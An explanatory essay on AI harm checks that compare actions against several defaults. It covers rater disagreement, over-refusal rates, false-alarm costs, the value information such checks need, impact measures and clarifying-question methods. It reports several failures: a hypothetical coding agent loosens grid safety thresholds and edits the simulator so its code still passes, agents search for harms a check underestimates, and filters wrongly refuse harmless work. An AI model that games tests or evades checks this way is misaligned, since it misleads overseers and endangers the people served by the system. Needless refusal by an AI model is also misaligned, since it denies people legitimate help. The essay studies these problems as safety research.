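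With more raters, the choice of rule matters even more. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 reliable raters judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions, and about 33% of the ratings were unsafe. The paper doesn't report how many conversations were called unsafe by at least one rater, or by all of them. But according to the website AIhub, the raters were almost evenly split on around 20% of the conversations. If we picked five raters at random for an evenly split conversation, at least one would call it unsafe 97% of the time, a majority 50% of the time, and all five 3% of the time.

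A majority of ordinary raters can also be too lenient by an expert's standards. In the same dataset, a safety expert labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority called safe, and only 4% the other way round.

Some disagreement comes from raters answering inconsistently. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier study with 40 raters for each of 990 conversations in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*. Nineteen people took part twice, four months apart. Eleven contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. A rule that needs only one objection counts these slips as real objections. The any-default rule does the same with errors in an automated check's harm estimates.

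Most of these figures probably overstate how often people disagree about everyday actions, because the researchers sought out difficult cases. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate 150 prompts. They aimed to take 64% of these from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, and found more disagreement about prompts of middling to fairly high harm. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, prioritized images on which earlier raters had split evenly. For the actions of AI agents, the closest figure comes from *AURA-Eval* (2026), in which three people rated the safety of each of 84 actions and disagreed about 14 (17%).

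### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal tests measure how often AI models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models make few mistakes on the older tests. On a harder one, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's model Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, for a total of almost a quarter.

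The filter and the model together act like an any-default rule, because a request gets an answer only if it passes both. The result is relevant to checks with several defaults because the stricter layer accounts for most of the refusals. But a test of prompts that sound dangerous is weak evidence of how often the system refuses ordinary requests.

A low refusal rate is good only if the system still catches harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured both refusals and catches for Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety filter. On a set of selected violations, the filter caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. If a check wrongly blocked 10% of harmless steps, and the errors were independent, only 12% of harmless 20-step tasks would finish without being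 blocked.

The filter and the model in these tests apply general ideas of what is dangerous and don't compare outcomes with an explicit default. The figures are error rates for current safety systems, and a check based on counterfactual harm could do better or worse.

### When a strict rule is affordable

A strict rule blocks much less useful work if the system applies it only to steps that it can't undo. The tasks in *SEAM*, the test for agents that operate computers, take at least 10 to 12 steps, and the risk lies in one irreversible step at the end. With five independent defaults that each have a 1% false alarm rate, a harmless 12-step task gets through 55% of the time if the system checks every step, and 95% of the time if it checks only the last. That check must still consider earlier screens, because no single screen in these tasks reveals the harm. *SEAM* also includes a harmless version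 of every task, with one fact changed, so testers can tell whether a strict check detects harm or just blocks everything.

Whether a stricter rule is worthwhile also depends on how severe the harm is and what share of actions are harmful. Suppose a check has the error rates from the disability study, and 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful. Out of a million actions, switching from the both-raters rule to the either-rater rule would prevent about 460 more harms and cause about 214,000 more false alarms. The switch is therefore worthwhile only if preventing one harm justifies about 470 false alarms. That could be true if the harm is a death, but probably not if it is a clumsy phrase. In the study, where almost a quarter of the responses were harmful, the same switch causes only 1.5 more false alarms for each additional harm it prevents.

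False alarms also waste less work when the system has a good fallback. An assistant that isn't allowed to send an email can save it as a draft, and most of the work is still useful. In the exploding bandit experiment, by contrast, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every arm, so agents with the most cautious guardrails earned little reward. When the check flags even doing nothing, there may be no good fallback.

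If a person is available, the check can refer contested actions to them instead of blocking them. If five independent defaults each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, a harmless 20-step task leads to about one referral on average, or 0.6 if the correlation is 0.5. One person can handle that for a few tasks a day, but not for thousands.

A second program could reduce the number of referrals by estimating which of the check's decisions are likely to be correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on existing safety filters. With one filter, Qwen3Guard, about 36% of decisions could stand without review if people accepted a 10% error rate among those decisions.

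## Does a range of defaults reduce the values that must be specified?

A strict check may be worth its false alarms if it spares people the harder job of writing down everything they value. Research on side effects had a similar aim. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI safety, describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn with a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects would have no such core, because words like "bad" and "important" depend on values. The list could also fail if the system became able to affect something nobody had thought to include.

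A harm check can do without a list of values because it only tests whether someone ends up worse off than under the default. But someone has to choose the default, and choosing well may require the values the check was supposed to make unnecessary. Keeping several defaults postpones that choice, though deciding which ones to keep may require nearly the same values.

The first question is whether naming a good set of candidate defaults takes less information about values than naming the correct default. The second is whether the difference matters, given everything else designers have to supply.

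### What people still have to supply

| Input | With one default | With several defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Needed to compare outcomes | Needed just as much, and on a common scale if the rule averages harms |
| Alternatives and causal model | Must cover the action and the default | Must cover the action and every default |
| Choice of default | Designers pick one | Designers decide which ones are plausible |
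| Weights and thresholds | A tolerance for harm | A tolerance for harm, plus weights under a weighted rule |
| Fallback | Not needed if the default is an available action, since it always passes | Needed if the check can flag every option |

Keeping a range makes only the choice of default easier. The other inputs stay the same or grow.

The utility function is probably the largest of the values that must be specified. Utility is an input to the formula that Bellot and colleagues use, and it is either 0 or 1, as in the treatment model. If some patients survived with kidney damage, someone would have to specify how bad that is compared with death, because no choice of default would determine it.

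Weights are also hard to get from ordinary moral rules. *The Application Matters* represents "first, do no harm" by counting a life saved as +1 and a death caused as −2, but −3 would fit the maxim equally well.

### What a range of defaults saves

Even so, a harm check needs much less than a complete account of what people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction where software controls two switches as two trains approach. People value the four possible outcomes as follows:

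| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 |

Suppose the software has the right value for the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1. If it is good enough at bringing about the outcome with the highest assigned value, it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to produce the worst outcome. To rule this out, designers would have to get every value right. Each extra switch doubles the number of outcomes, so a junction with 20 switches has more than a million.

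A harm check with a default utility of 0.4 requires people to judge only whether each outcome is worse than 0.4, so they don't have to decide how much better 0.9 is than 0.7. The check also gives the same verdicts for any default above 0 and up to 0.4, so people who disagree within that range don't have to agree on a number. They have to choose only if someone proposes a default such as 0.8, which would change the verdicts on the two outcomes in which one train turns.

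The check still depends on a correct judgment about the crash. If it uses the software's mistaken value of 1, it will allow the crash under every default. Cross and colleagues have a more hopeful result for cases where people regard some outcomes as perfect. If people assign at least three different values, disaster is certain only if the system is wrong about more outcomes than people consider perfect. A default utility has a similar effect, because it treats every outcome at or above the default as equally acceptable. But a disaster can happen without being certain, and one wrong value for the crash is enough for the check to allow it.

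We can count what designers save by not having to identify the correct default. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose there are 1,024 possible defaults, all equally likely to be correct. Naming the correct one takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Now divide the defaults into 32 groups of 32. Naming the group that contains the correct default takes only 5 bits. In general, narrowing $N$ equally likely defaults to a group of $m$ takes

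$$\log_2\frac{N}{m}$$

bits. The designers have supplied half the information, and the correct default is certain to be in the set.

Leaving 5 bits unspecified can cause false alarms, because under the any-default rule each of the 31 wrong defaults in the group can raise them. Keeping all 1,024 defaults requires no bits, but the check might then flag everything. Specifying less about values therefore reduces the useful work the system can do, unless the 32 defaults agree about the actions it actually considers.

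### What the count assumes

Saving 5 bits is trivial compared with the information needed to write the list of 1,024 defaults, which the count leaves out. Describing each default in 20 words would take about 20,000 words, and whoever wrote them would already have used a lot of moral and practical knowledge.

Some lists of candidates can be generated by a rule instead of written out. For example, the candidates could be default utilities from 0 up in steps of 1/1,024, so that one group of 32 runs from 0.500 to 0.530. Since only the highest candidate matters under the any-default rule, naming this group has the same effect as setting a single default of 0.530. The 5 bits saved are therefore only what rounding a number would save.

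Designers must also fix the groups in advance. If they can pick any 32 defaults, there are so many possible sets that recording their choice takes about 202 bits, roughly 20 times as many as naming one default. A range is easy to specify when the candidates fall into natural groups, such as "every policy under which the patient gets some treatment", but hard to specify when people have to judge each candidate separately.

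Finally, the count assumes that all the defaults are equally likely. A default with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to name. If designers are already 50% sure that standard care is correct, naming it takes one bit, so using a range instead saves at most that one bit.

Specifying a complete objective could take vastly more information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a highly capable system that maximizes a fixed objective based on outcomes. Let $r^*$ be what the designers want, $\hat r$ the objective they give the system, and $I(r^*;\hat r)$ the number of bits that the objective contains about what they want. For the results to be acceptable on average, it must satisfy

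$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable average value, and $q$ is slightly above the average value that results from maximizing an objective unrelated to what people want. $p$ is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome if it tried. If $v$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. The expression in brackets is only about 2.3 bits and roughly reflects the work of identifying one acceptable outcome. The factor of a million arises because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

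This bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider the case where similar outcomes share a value, and they still expect the number of values to be enormous. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

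A harm check seems well suited to this case. If the default is "people keep running the grid as they do now", the check could flag any plan that makes blackouts more likely, including ones nobody had foreseen. This short description could greatly reduce what must be specified. But the check has to predict the blackout, and the agent has a reason to search for plans whose harm the check underestimates.

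The bound can also apply to an agent and its check combined. If each plan leads to one outcome with certainty, and the check depends only on outcomes, then rejecting a plan is equivalent to giving it the lowest possible score. The agent's goal and the check then form one fixed objective, and a few bits of information about defaults would not make that objective safe for a highly capable agent to maximize. The theorem does not cover a check that compares outcomes with those of default actions, because its results also depend on what would otherwise have happened.

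Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about what people want can improve an agent's results, if the agent is kept close enough to how it would act without that information. A strict harm check restricts an agent in a somewhat similar way. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement would be, so the agent might be safe but only slightly useful.

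### Leaving out absurd defaults

Designers need values even to exclude "give every patient a lethal dose" from the range of defaults. Patient records can show what the dose does, but not that it is the wrong default to compare a treatment with. Designers must also exclude every other absurd default, because a single very strict or very lenient one can decide almost every verdict, depending on the rule.

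The values needed to exclude a lethal dose as a default are at least widely shared. A family and a hospital that disagree about a missed tumour would both exclude the lethal dose. The best reason to think that a range reduces the values that must be specified is that people can agree a default is absurd without agreeing on which default is correct.

Borderline defaults are harder to rule in or out. Suppose one proposed default for a small rural hospital is the best care available anywhere in the world. With zero tolerance and the any-default rule, the check would flag most of what the hospital does as harmful. People who would all exclude the lethal dose will disagree about whether the hospital's patients are entitled to that comparison, which is a question about justice and public spending.

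Some developers rely on an AI model's judgment instead of a list. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes the constitution in which Anthropic asks its model Claude to weigh an action's harms and benefits. Claude is to consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether Claude causes it directly. It also considers the action's counterfactual impact, which may be small if a request concerns freely available information. The default here is what the person could have found out anyway, and Claude has to work that out for each request. Under the constitution, an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

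This approach avoids listing defaults and setting numerical weights. The values have to come from training and examples instead, and it is harder for outsiders to see which comparison the model made.

### Objective, safe and useful

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general form of this worry about impact measures, which penalize a system for changing the world. Shah expects, but does not claim to have proved, that no impact measure can be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (leaving the system able to do worthwhile things). A huge penalty on everything except inaction is objective and safe, but the system will do nothing. Removing the penalty is also objective and lets the system work, but it doesn't prevent any catastrophes.

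*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. A robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool, but on the way it will kick a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket. The damage is difficult to undo if someone has balanced the salts in the bucket for an industrial process, and impossible to undo if the water is from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died.

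The robot could always avoid the bucket, and Alex Turner, whose work on side effects introduced the stepwise inaction default, commented that there is no real risk in doing so. Armstrong replied that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket or do something similar. Every action causes a huge, irreversible loss according to some possible utility function, so a robot that avoided all such losses could never act.

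Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that the robot could estimate how costly it would be to recreate the contents of the bucket. For goals that use the water, spilling an expensive mixture would be a greater loss than spilling a cheap one, so the robot would be more careful with the expensive one. This might protect the industrial water without any information about human preferences. It would probably not protect the bath water, because hardly any goals depend on those particular molecules.

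Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on stepwise relative reachability, argued in a comment on Armstrong's post that an impact measure may use human preferences if it needs less information about them than learning human values in general would. Designers could give more weight to states that people care about, and the system could infer some of those preferences from how people have arranged the world. Armstrong agreed, arguing that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact, so a system needs only some of their values.

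Krakovna was more cautious in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She largely agreed with Shah that a useful impact measure can't ignore values, and called research on side effects "minimalistic value alignment". But she was not certain that learning the preferences an impact measure needs is easier than learning values in general. A separate impact measure might still let people inspect that part of the system's goals on its own.

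Shah's claim doesn't rule out harm checks, because definitions of harm include a utility function and so are not objective in Shah's sense. But the bucket example shows a limit of using a range of defaults. If the check compares kicking the bucket with walking around the pool and with standing still, the bucket stays full under both defaults, so the verdict about the water is the same. Kicking is harmful if it is the husband's bath water, but harmless if nobody cares about the water. Adding more defaults doesn't represent this uncertainty, because it is about utility.

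Designers could add a range of utility functions as well. But if the check flags an action that is harmful under any of them, the robot can't kick any bucket that might matter to someone. If it flags only actions that are harmful under all of them, the robot may spill the bath water. Safety and usefulness conflict again, and resolving the conflict requires information about what people value.

Defaults do help with a different part of the problem, which is detecting harm from inaction. Krakovna's comment mentions a robot that has to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, and suggests giving the impact penalty a low weight so that the robot will act. A harm check that included "someone puts out the fire" among its defaults would flag a robot that stayed behind to protect the bucket.

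### Asking only the questions that matter

The robot could also ask somebody about the bucket. Research on such questions gives a way to measure how much people need to specify. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) describes a system that is given the effects of its actions but only rough limits on how much each result is worth. It asks questions such as "Is this worth at least 5?", and each answer narrows one range.

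As long as some values are uncertain, the system needs a rule for choosing a plan. Suppose plan A is worth 3 and plan B is worth between 2 and 10.

- **Maximin** chooses the plan with the better worst case. That is A, because B might be worth only 2.
- **Minimax regret** chooses the plan that could lose the least compared with the best alternative. Choosing A could lose 7 if B turns out to be worth 10, while choosing B could lose at most 1, so this rule chooses B.

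Regret resembles harm measured against the best available action as the default. It is calculated separately for each possible set of values, so a plan scores badly only if another plan would have been better under the same values.

The system can choose between A and B by asking whether B is worth at least 3. If the answer is yes, it should choose B, and otherwise it should choose A. After a "yes", B could still be worth anything from 3 to 10, but the choice doesn't depend on the exact value.

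Regan and Boutilier tested this approach on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown values. Their best method selects questions about values that could affect either the current plan or the alternative that could outperform it by the most. On average, it found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions and a plan that was certain to be optimal after fewer than 100, or less than two per value. By the end, the uncertain ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. A simpler method, which always selects a question about the widest range, cut that figure to 15.6% but was slower to find good plans. Much of the information it collected about people's preferences had no bearing on the decision.

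In a second test, a system had to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown values. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only about 12% of the values, while questions based on maximin concerned about 68%. Finding each of the 900 values separately to within 1/256 of its range would take 7,200 yes-or-no questions, so asking only about the values that mattered took about 97% fewer questions.

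These figures depend on correct answers and on having the list of values and their initial limits. The problems were also small, and the reduction could be larger or smaller in a hospital.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies similar methods to side effects. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The user has said that some things may change and others may not. The robot leaves everything else alone until it has permission, so getting too few answers makes it less useful but not less safe.

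Most of the method consists of working out which questions are worth asking. The robot never asks about the office's other door and other box, because no optimal route would involve them, whatever the user permitted. It also has no reason to ask about moving a box if the user has forbidden it to open the door behind the boxes. In simulated tests with ten carpets, the method did better than simpler ones, especially when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

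When the robot doesn't know of any permitted route, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, try to find a safe route, or prove that there is none, with as few questions as possible. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it may change feature 1, and a 60% chance for each of the others. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. Always asking about the feature most likely to get a "yes" takes 2.24.

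The same reasoning can reduce the number of judgments people must make about defaults. Suppose the treatment model uses the any-default rule with a tolerance of 0.2, and nobody has decided which of the three options belong in the candidate set. Including withholding treatment in the set makes no difference, because no option has an expected harm above 0.10 compared with it. If either treatment is a default, the check flags withholding treatment and allows both treatments. Designers can therefore ask whether one treatment is a default, and ask about the other only if the answer is "no". With zero tolerance, they need two or three answers, so in this model the stricter check requires more information about values as well as blocking more actions.

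More recent work extends these methods but finds limits to them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) varies the form of the question to suit the situation. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) covers cases where feedback fits several reward functions and there are no probabilities for choosing between them. Its method chooses the reward function that minimizes the worst possible loss, even if that function doesn't fit the feedback. For some tasks, the feedback is too limited to keep that loss acceptable. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound which implies that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks, and recommends choosing the tasks carefully.

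That favours a harm check with a narrow task, for which people can list the relevant defaults and outcomes. Well-chosen questions can reduce the work of judging a list, but they can't reveal what is missing from it. Zhang and colleagues mention a housekeeping robot that lets the cat escape by leaving doors open. If the robot's list includes doors but not the cat, it may ask whether it can leave a door open, and its owner may say yes without thinking of the cat.
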